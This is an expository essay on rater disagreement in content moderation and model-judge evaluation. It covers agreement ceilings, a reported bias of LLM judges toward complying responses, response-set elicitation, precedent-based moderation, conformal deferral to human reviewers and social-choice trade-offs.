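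The 0.73 limit applies to a classifier that outputs only yes or no. A graded score could do better, because it can rank a death threat above the potholes comment. Suppose a test set has four comments that 90%, 60%, 30% and 0% of raters call toxic. A classifier that outputs the majority label has an AUROC of 0.80 against individual votes, while one that outputs the share of raters who call each comment toxic has an AUROC of 0.88. Gordon and colleagues chose the yes-or-no case deliberately, because a site must eventually remove a comment or leave it up.

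Their method also treats all of a rater's inconsistency as noise. That is reasonable when the rater clicked the wrong button, but a rater who finds the comment borderline may have no dominant answer to recover.

A newer classifier that outputs one label per comment has the same limit on the same data as the classifiers of 2021, because the limit comes from the raters. To handle the disagreement differently, Gordon and his colleagues later developed jury learning, which lets a developer choose whose answers count. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that content moderators who used it chose more diverse juries than the full set of raters, and that 14% of toxicity decisions changed. Other researchers have turned to the language models that now do much of the judging.

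### Model judges on divided pairs

Developers often compare chatbots by asking a language model to judge which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues tested such a judge on pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the instructions from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. The judge could declare a tie, and the table shows how often it picked a winner instead.

| Human votes on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
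|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly diverging preferences | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner seven percentage points less often on diverging pairs, but this difference disappeared on the strongly diverging ones. If these were the same test pairs Zhang and colleagues used for their reward models, HelpSteer2 had fewer than 150 diverging pairs, so the difference could be due to chance.

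Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a divided pair a tie. That would stop a benchmark from rewarding one side of a disagreement, but a tie usually means that the responses are about equally good, so it doesn't describe a divided pair accurately. Naming a winner isn't necessarily a mistake, because if three raters in four prefer one response, a judge that picks it is right about the majority's preference.

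The greater problem is that the judge is consistently biased toward certain kinds of response. Zhang and colleagues examined diverging pairs from MultiPref whose prompts came from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers. When one response complied and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons with refusals that didn't, while those that plainly stated an inability to comply won only 22%. Even refusals that criticized the user's request or values won 65%.

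These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the share of raters who preferred each response. A pair counts as diverging even when three raters prefer the complying response and one strongly prefers the refusal, so the judge's choices may partly reflect the majority preference.

Even so, the effect on a chatbot's ranking could be substantial. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, except that on 10% of prompts one complies and the other refuses. If the judge applies the preference that Zhang and colleagues measured, and a tie counts as half a win, the chatbot that refuses has an overall win rate of about 47% instead of 50%. A reader of the leaderboard would conclude that it is slightly less capable, when the only difference is that it follows a stricter content rule.

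Unclear prompts produce a similar bias. A chatbot can ask the user what they meant or answer several readings of the prompt at once. Zhang and colleagues had a judge score both kinds of response from 1 to 10. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and requests for clarification averaged 6.94. The requests may have scored lower because they can look unhelpful when the conversation ends there.

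A single verdict can also make a model judge look more certain than it is. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) studied how much model judges' ratings vary when they rate the same text repeatedly. Running a judge several times would reveal this variation, but it would not reveal a consistent bias toward compliance.

### The WildBench check

To see whether these biases affect a real benchmark, Zhang and colleagues examined WildBench, which uses real users' prompts and a language model as the judge. It had no human votes showing which prompts divide people, so they used their five-point reward model to predict this. They used the model to calculate how divisive each response from WildBench's five top-ranked chatbots was, then averaged the results for each prompt. They read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, which make up 5% of the benchmark.

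On 21 of the 50 prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were unclear. On six of these, one of the chatbots asked for clarification, and that response lost in five of the six cases.

The first result is strong evidence of a preference for compliance on prompts like these. The second is based on six cases, so the true rate of losses could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. Neither result shows how often the problem occurs in WildBench as a whole, because the researchers chose to read the prompts that their model rated most divisive. People didn't vote on these prompts, so the claim that they would disagree rests on the model's prediction and the researchers' reading.

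### Choosing a judge by its agreement with people

Developers usually check how well a model judge agrees with human ratings before relying on it. This check can mislead when a task has more than one reasonable answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons a task might have several. It may be ambiguous, with too little information to settle on one interpretation, or vague, with no clear place to draw the line.

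*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice with response-set elicitation, in which raters select every answer that seems reasonable. With response sets, a site can remove a comment if, say, at least half the raters include "toxic" in their selections.

In this invented example, 100 raters and two model judges consider the same comment. Sixty raters tick "not toxic", but 30 of them would also have accepted "toxic".

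| | Forced choice | All reasonable answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 raters | 40 "toxic", 60 "not toxic" | 70 include "toxic" | Remove |
| Judge X | "Not toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Keep |
| Judge Y | "Toxic" | Both | Remove |

Judge X matches the majority under forced choice, so it scores higher on the usual check. Judge Y makes the decision that the raters' full answers support. Like many of the raters, it marks both answers as reasonable, but it picks the minority's answer when it has to choose one. If this happens on many comments, a developer using that check will choose the wrong judge.

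Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual checks selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets, though the typical loss was smaller. In an example on the project's code page, OpenAI's o3-mini ranks fourth under forced choice, although it is the best judge by the study's own standard.

The researchers measured the judge's performance on two tasks. In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to remove, and each decision should match the one based on the raters' answers. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates what share of a chatbot's outputs are toxic. A judge can do well at estimation and badly at filtering, because its mistakes may cancel out in the estimate. If it wrongly labels ten outputs as toxic and ten others as non-toxic, its estimate is exactly right.

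Prevalence estimates can be far off when the mistakes all go in the same direction. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 outputs. Nearly all raters call 50 of them toxic, and another 150 get the same answers as the comment in the table. If a site counts an output as toxic when at least half the raters accept that label, 20% of the outputs are toxic, but a judge that follows the forced-choice majority would report 5%.

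An earlier version of the study by Guerdan and colleagues, with eight models, reports an error of similar size. In one task, judges rated whether summaries were fluent. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first by one common forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

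In these experiments, the models gave response sets, but the human datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers therefore had to assume what share of the raters who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They had made the same kind of assumption in their analysis of Civil Comments, but this time they used a range of values taken from the models. The study shows that forced choice can lead to a poor choice of judge, but how often this happens depends on that share, which nobody measured in these raters.

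If that share is below about 20% to 30%, the simplest alternative, comparing the judge's and the raters' forced-choice distributions with KL(human‖judge), works nearly as well. In the earlier version, it selected judges almost as good as those selected with response sets. The code page recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, so the choice between the two measures isn't settled. Measures that first reduce the human ratings to one label per item did worse even when that share was low.

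Response sets also change the agreement ceiling. In the earlier example, 30% of raters would accept only "toxic" for the potholes comment and 50% would accept either answer. The forced-choice votes split 60/40, which puts the ceiling at 60%, but 80% of raters find "toxic" reasonable. Removing the comment would therefore be unacceptable to 20% of raters, half as many as one would infer from the forced-choice votes.

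### What each remedy costs

Zhang and colleagues recommend that general tests of ability use only items people agree on. This removes the judge's bias against refusals and raises the ceiling close to 100%. It requires no new ratings if the votes already exist, but it can discard a lot of data, including 39% of the pairs in MultiPref.

Dropping divided items also removes many of the cases on which safety rules differ. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, and raters are split on 20 of them because they are borderline requests. One chatbot refuses all 20 and another complies with all of them. Both give good answers to 76 of the other 80. Without the borderline requests, both score 95%, and someone choosing between them couldn't see the difference from their scores. A developer could leave the divided items out of the main score and report separately how often each chatbot refuses, complies or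 asks for clarification on them.

Divided items are also hard to find. Four raters will all agree on about 16% of pairs that split the population 60/40, so some divided pairs will stay in the test. Using a reward model to find them is cheaper than collecting votes, but the best one that Zhang and colleagues trained scored a divided pair higher than another pair only about 65% of the time. Filtering a benchmark this way would remove many uncontroversial items and leave in many divided ones.

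A developer can instead keep every item and score answers against the split. A simple version gives each answer credit equal to the share of raters who chose it, so "toxic" earns 0.6 on the potholes comment and "not toxic" earns 0.4. A model then loses more credit for a mistake on a clear case than on a borderline one. But this method still rewards a model for always giving the majority's answer. To reward a graded answer, the developer has to compare the model's probabilities with the raters' shares, using one of the distance measures described earlier.

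Scoring against the split requires more ratings per item. For 1,000 items, ten raters each would provide 10,000 ratings, compared with 3,000 from panels of three. It also still penalizes a cautious content rule. If 60% of raters want a chatbot to answer a certain request, a chatbot that refuses gets less credit than one that complies, even if its developer chose to have it refuse whenever a sizeable minority considers a request unsafe.

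Response sets need a new form and clear instructions, but not necessarily a whole new dataset. In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 ratings collected in both formats were enough to select judges almost as well as full response sets. From these ratings, the developer calculates the proportion of people who ticked "not toxic" but also accepted "toxic", then uses it to adjust the remaining forced-choice votes.

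This shortcut assumes that the proportion is the same for every item in a task. That seems unlikely, because people are presumably more willing to accept "toxic" for the potholes comment than for a thank-you note. If the proportion is 30%, the adjustment implies that 30% of raters would accept "toxic" for a comment that nobody ticked as toxic. A site with a 25% removal threshold would then remove every comment. The shortcut is safer with higher thresholds, or when the 100 ratings include enough borderline items to estimate the proportion for those items separately.

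The extra work for raters depends on the form. Selecting all reasonable answers may be easier than struggling with a yes-or-no question, but it could take longer when there are many options. According to the code page, this needs more research. Adding a clearly defined "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question collects the same information with less change to the form.

With response sets, the developer must also decide what share of raters have to find a label reasonable before it applies, a decision that forced choice hides. The comment in the table counts as toxic at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%. A developer could pick whichever threshold makes its chatbot look safest, so a published toxicity rate should include results for several thresholds.

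## Who should decide a borderline case, and when is a sharp line right?

A filter has to either show the potholes comment or hide it. A classifier that predicts the 60/40 split perfectly doesn't make that decision, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. Suppose seeing the comment costs each reader who objects to it an amount a, and losing it costs each of the others an amount b. If a share p of readers object, hiding the comment does less harm than showing it when

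p > b / (a + b)

If the two losses are equal, the cut-off is 0.5 and the site hides the comment. If losing a harmless comment is twice as bad as seeing an offensive one, the cut-off is 0.67 and the comment stays up. The formula also gives every reader's objection equal weight, which not everyone would accept.

### Three rules for the same votes

In this invented example, three of the ten raters belong to a religious minority. The last three columns show what a site would do under each of three rules.

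| Post | All raters who object | Minority raters who object | Hide if a majority objects | Hide if anyone objects | Hide if most minority raters object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The potholes comment | 6 of 10 | 1 of 3 | Hide | Hide | Show |
| A joke about the minority's religious dress | 3 of 10 | 3 of 3 | Show | Hide | Hide |
| A film review that calls an actor wooden | 1 of 10 | 0 of 3 | Show | Hide | Show |

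The majority rule leaves the joke up even though everyone the joke is about objects to it. The "anyone objects" rule hides all three posts, and it gets stricter as the panel grows. If 5% of the population would object to the film review, a panel of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 100 has a 99% chance. The third rule protects the minority from the joke, but there is no obvious reason to let the same three people decide about potholes. A site using this rule has to decide which group each post concerns before it can count votes.

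### The case for a sharp line

A content rule can differ from most raters' opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own opinions, to capture the range of views. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one view, set out in the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general, but labels collected for one purpose work badly for the other. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that should catch only explicit hate against sexual minorities. The classifier can't learn this from raters who followed open-ended instructions, because their labels will also cover implicit hate.

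On the prescriptive view, an institution such as a website or an AI developer writes the rule and is responsible for it. A 60/40 split among raters then means that the rule is unclear or that some of them misapplied it.

Under a written rule, two people who post the same insult get the same treatment. They can read the rule before posting, whereas they can't know how a panel will vote. A moderator can cite the rule when removing a post, and the user can appeal the moderator's reading of it. Röttger and colleagues add that outsiders can review and challenge the belief behind a written rule. They can do this only if the rule is public, and a whistleblower had to leak the 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators were using in 2021.

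Written rules can also produce a lot of agreement. Röttger and colleagues divided 60 raters into three equal groups, and each group labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| What the raters received | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

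The detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement, while the short definition removed none. Judging from the kappas, raters used the rarer label for about 17% of tweets with the guidelines and 21% without, so the guidelines didn't work simply by pushing everyone towards the same label. The experiment shows that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but it can't show that the rule is a good one.

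A developer can get a sharp decision without hard labels. A classifier can be trained to predict the share of raters who object, and the site can apply a cut-off to that prediction and move it later without retraining. This works when the site's rule is based on the same criteria the raters use and differs only in strictness. If the rule exempts insults to politicians, for example, no cut-off on a general toxicity score will enforce it.

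### Whom the majority leaves out

The main objection to a majority cut-off is that the people a post attacks are often too few to affect the result. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to flag a random comment. Dutta and colleagues describe a similar result on Civil Comments, where African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments more toxic than a control pool from neither group did.

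A majority can also be too strict with a minority. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black raters were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A lower cut-off would remove more attacks on Black users but also more of their ordinary speech, so changing the cut-off can't solve both problems.

The majority view also depends on whom the developer recruits. In a pilot for their study of political comments, Weerasooriya and colleagues found that 66% of their raters were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. They then set quotas, and the final pool was 35% Democrats, 35% Republicans and 30% independents. Even the two groups that agreed most, Democrats and independents, had a kappa of only 0.43. Suppose a comment offends 30% of Democrats, 80% of Republicans and 50% of independents. About 44% of the pilot pool would object, compared with 54% of the final pool,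 so a majority rule would hide the comment only with the final pool.

These differences might suggest letting each group decide about the posts that target it, but people in the same group disagree a great deal too. Dutta and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each pool using Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.20 among African American raters, 0.27 among LGBTQ raters and 0.24 in the control pool. Agreement between raters from different pools was only slightly lower, at 0.18 to 0.21. To compare the two, they divided the agreement between pools by the geometric mean of the agreement within them. For the African American and control pools, this gives

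0.184 / √(0.202 × 0.240) = 0.84

A value of 1 would mean people agree as much with the other pool as with their own. The three pairs of pools scored between 0.80 and 0.84, so most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone belonged to the same group.

A group's average opinion can still differ from everyone else's. If 40% of a targeted group and 25% of everyone else would flag a comment, two members of the group will disagree about it 48% of the time, and a member and an outsider 45%. A rater's group is therefore a weak predictor of that rater's answer, although members are clearly more likely to object than outsiders.

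This means three members are too few for a site that wants to consult a targeted group. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative spread of opinion on each item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. Averaging separate heads for each rater, as in the HateXplain experiment, can let the majority outvote the group again. Involving the group in writing the rule is cheaper. Röttger and colleagues warn that prescriptive guidelines may otherwise leave out its views, and a few people who explain why a joke is hurtful can influence a rule more than they could influence a vote.

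### Deciding by precedent

Written rules leave gaps, and courts fill them partly by comparing new cases with old ones. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried this with content decisions. Participants from three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and members of two demographic groups rated the toxicity of posts. Some worked from written guidelines, while others saw similar past cases and marked the ones that applied, which determined the decision.

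Precedents matched the group's judgments better than guidelines did in four of the five groups. Accuracy was 16 to 23 percentage points higher when people chose the precedents and 21 to 33 points higher when a language model did. The improvement was significant only when the precedents were binding. Much of the benefit disappeared when participants could consult the old cases and then decide for themselves. Precedents also carry over old mistakes. If a group ignored a minority's objections in past decisions, following those decisions will repeat the error.

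Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, apply the idea on a larger scale at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each post into a structured description, including its main claim, its topic and any suspicious phrases word for word.
2. The software finds the 16 most similar descriptions in a library of 40,000 labeled posts.
3. Each of these precedents votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post, and the label with the most votes wins.
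4. If no precedent is similar enough, a person reviews the post.

When the content rule changes, moderators relabel the affected precedents without changing the models. To test this, Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts that might stir up hostility between men and women, and had expert moderators sort them into four levels of risk. They then added four exemptions, such as one for factual posts about a single person that don't generalise to a whole sex. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, although the text of those posts stayed the same. Labels like these record an institution's decision, so no survey of readers could have predicted the change.

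### Why sorting by meaning lowers disagreement

Lu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for sorting cases finely. Suppose a classifier treats a whole region of posts alike, and a share q of them break the rule. Two posts drawn at random from the region have different labels with probability 2q(1 − q). Now divide the region into clusters by meaning, where cluster j holds a share λ_j of the posts and a share p_j of those break the rule. The average disagreement within clusters is lower by

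2q(1 − q) − Σ λ_j · 2p_j(1 − p_j) = 2 Var(p_j)

Because q is the weighted average of the p_j, the terms without squares cancel. This leaves 2(Σ λ_j p_j² − q²), which is twice the variance of the clusters' rates. A variance can't be negative, so the average can't rise.

For example, suppose half of the posts that contain a certain slur break the rule. Two of these posts picked at random will have different labels 50% of the time. Now suppose half the posts aim the slur at someone, and 90% of those break the rule, while the other half quote it, and 10% of those do. Two posts picked at random from the same cluster will have different labels 18% of the time.

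A single cluster can still be more mixed than the original region. If 20% of a region's posts break the rule, dividing it might produce one cluster where 10% do and another, a third as large, where 50% do. The average disagreement falls from 32% to 26%, but it is 50% in the smaller cluster, because the division has grouped the borderline posts together without deciding whether they break the rule.

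In this argument, p is the share of posts with a given label, where each post has one label. Elsewhere in the discussion of splits, p is the share of raters who choose a label for a single post. Sorting posts into clusters can't change that share, so two raters drawn at random will disagree about the potholes comment 48% of the time whichever cluster it is in. The formula also gives a perfect result when every post has its own cluster, but those clusters wouldn't help a moderator judge the next post.

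The experiments in *CaseLaw* measured accuracy, not disagreement between raters. Precision is the share of posts assigned to a risk level that belong there, and recall is the share of posts belonging to a risk level that are assigned to it. The table averages both over the four levels. Class-RAG is a trained classifier that also retrieves examples.

| System | Precision and recall, original rule | Precision and recall, changed rule |
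|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% and 83.9% | 82.9% and 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% and 78.6% | 66.0% and 66.1% |
| Language model with a fixed set of precedents | 64.9% and 64.9% | 54.1% and 53.8% |

The system in the last row kept its old precedents after the rule changed, so its drop partly shows the value of updating them. The labels came from moderators who had to redo a batch unless they agreed on more than 95% of a sample. This is a sensible way to enforce a rule, but it removes most of the disagreement before the test begins.

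The study provides better evidence on consistency. When Lu and colleagues processed each post five times, the five closest precedents never changed with their own description model, but changed for 8% to 23% of posts with three general-purpose models. But the system needs a large library, since its average F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases and 83.8% with 40,000.

### What better guidelines leave unsettled

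Guidelines can settle which features count, for example whether insults to politicians do, but raters may still disagree about how insulting a comment must be to count. More examples could narrow this disagreement, but a new comment can always fall between two examples.

Röttger and colleagues expect some subjectivity to persist because guidelines have gaps and raters have biases they don't notice. They cite work in which targeted instructions reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that legal experts may differ even when they apply criminal law, where the definitions are about as prescriptive as they can be.

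People may also understand a rule perfectly and think it is wrong. Guidelines can hide this disagreement, because raters who follow them will agree with each other whatever they believe. The raters with 94% agreement in Röttger and colleagues' study may therefore have held opinions about hate speech as varied as the first group's. A developer who wants to know whether users accept a rule has to ask them separately.

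### Sending uncertain cases to people

A site can also let a classifier decide the clear cases and send the rest to human reviewers. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, do this with a small language model that makes two predictions about each comment: whether the majority would call it toxic, and how much raters would disagree. They measure disagreement as

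d = 1 − 2|a − 0.5|

where a is the share of raters who say "toxic". A unanimous comment has a d of 0, an even split has a d of 1, and the potholes comment has a d of 0.8.

They decide which predictions to trust with conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set a margin of safety. For each comment in a set that the model hasn't trained on, they calculate 1 minus the probability it gave to the majority label. They then find the value that about 90% of these results don't exceed. If that value is 0.7, the model keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A new comment with a 0.9 probability of being toxic keeps only "toxic", while one with a probability of 0.6 keeps both labels and goes to a reviewer. A comment also goes to a reviewer if the top of the plausible range for d exceeds a limit that the moderators choose.

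The method guarantees that the labels it keeps will include the majority label at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new comments resemble the ones used to set the margin. The guarantee may not hold for a particular kind of comment. The method could be right every time on the easiest 80% of comments and half the time on the other 20%. The automatic decisions can also be less than 90% accurate. When the method keeps both labels, one of them is always the majority label, so all the misses fall on the other comments. If it keeps both labels for 40% of comments, about one in six automatic decisions could go against the majority. The guarantee also covers only the majority label, so it doesn't protect a group that the majority outvotes.

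Reviewers might also have a lot to read. Villate-Castillo and colleagues don't report the total share of comments sent for review, but their error rates imply a minimum. When they set the limit so that the two main versions of the model caught 85% of the comments that divided raters, those versions also flagged 56% to 65% of the others, so more than half of all comments would go to a person. This is partly because the plausible ranges for d were wide, averaging 0.63 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary site might send fewer comments for review, because the test comments were unusually contentious. The researchers kept only comments with at least ten raters, which raised the toxic share from 8% to 39%.

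Reviewers who receive deferred cases still need a rule or a set of precedents for deciding them. If they follow their own opinions, the potholes comment has a 60% chance of being removed, depending on who opens it. Each decision can become a precedent for the next reviewer.

### Every way of combining preferences has a cost

If the institution lets people's preferences decide, it still has to choose how to combine them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only how people rank those two, and avoid giving one person all the power.

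Suppose a chatbot can answer a risky question fully, answer with a warning, or refuse. Three equally large groups of users rank the options differently:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Full answer | Warning | Refusal |
| Group 2 | Warning | Refusal | Full answer |
| Group 3 | Refusal | Full answer | Warning |

If two-thirds of users prefer a full answer to a warning, two-thirds prefer a warning to a refusal, and two-thirds prefer a refusal to a full answer, then a two-thirds majority will prefer a different response whatever the chatbot does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a method called maximal lotteries, which would pick each option a third of the time in this case. This treats the groups equally, but it gives different users different responses to the same question, losing the consistency that makes sharp lines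 attractive.

Developers also choose a voting rule when they choose training labels, perhaps without realizing it. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the share of raters who prefer each response in a pair ranks responses by Borda count, at least under ideal conditions. According to the survey, training on only the majority label for each pair produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat head-to-head. In the earlier example about red wine on a carpet, the Borda count favors the short answer, but the Copeland rule favors the long one because it beats both rivals. Borda tends to reward responses that few people dislike, which may be bland, while Copeland can favor a response that a large minority strongly dislikes.

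A choice between keeping and removing a post can't produce a cycle, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give strong feelings. The survey compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first response wins if we multiply people's values together, which penalises leaving anyone badly off. A developer can't learn which response a fairness-minded rule should prefer from one comparison per rater, though two per rater can be enough under some conditions.

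### Leaving the choice to users

Some of these choices don't need a collective answer. If each reader can set their own filter, the 60% who dislike the potholes comment can hide it and the other 40% can read it, whereas a single decision for everyone would disappoint one side. The evidence on groups also favors individual settings, because people within a group differ so much that a filter for "LGBTQ readers" would be wrong for many of them.

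Personal filters work less well when a post harms someone other than its reader. Hiding a threat does not protect the person threatened, and filtering out a post that contains one's home address does not stop others from seeing it. Filters also put the work on the people who receive the most abuse. Other users may not know what they want to filter until they have seen it, and the site still has to choose a default for anyone who never opens the settings. Halpern and colleagues' worry about echo chambers applies here too, since readers could filter out opposing opinions along with insults.

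It therefore seems reasonable to use a shared sharp line for threats, private information and other content that can harm people who never see it, and to give readers more control over rudeness. The potholes comment is probably a case of rudeness. A site would still need a rule for telling the two kinds of content apart, and raters would disagree about how to apply it to some posts, such as a joke that some read as a threat.
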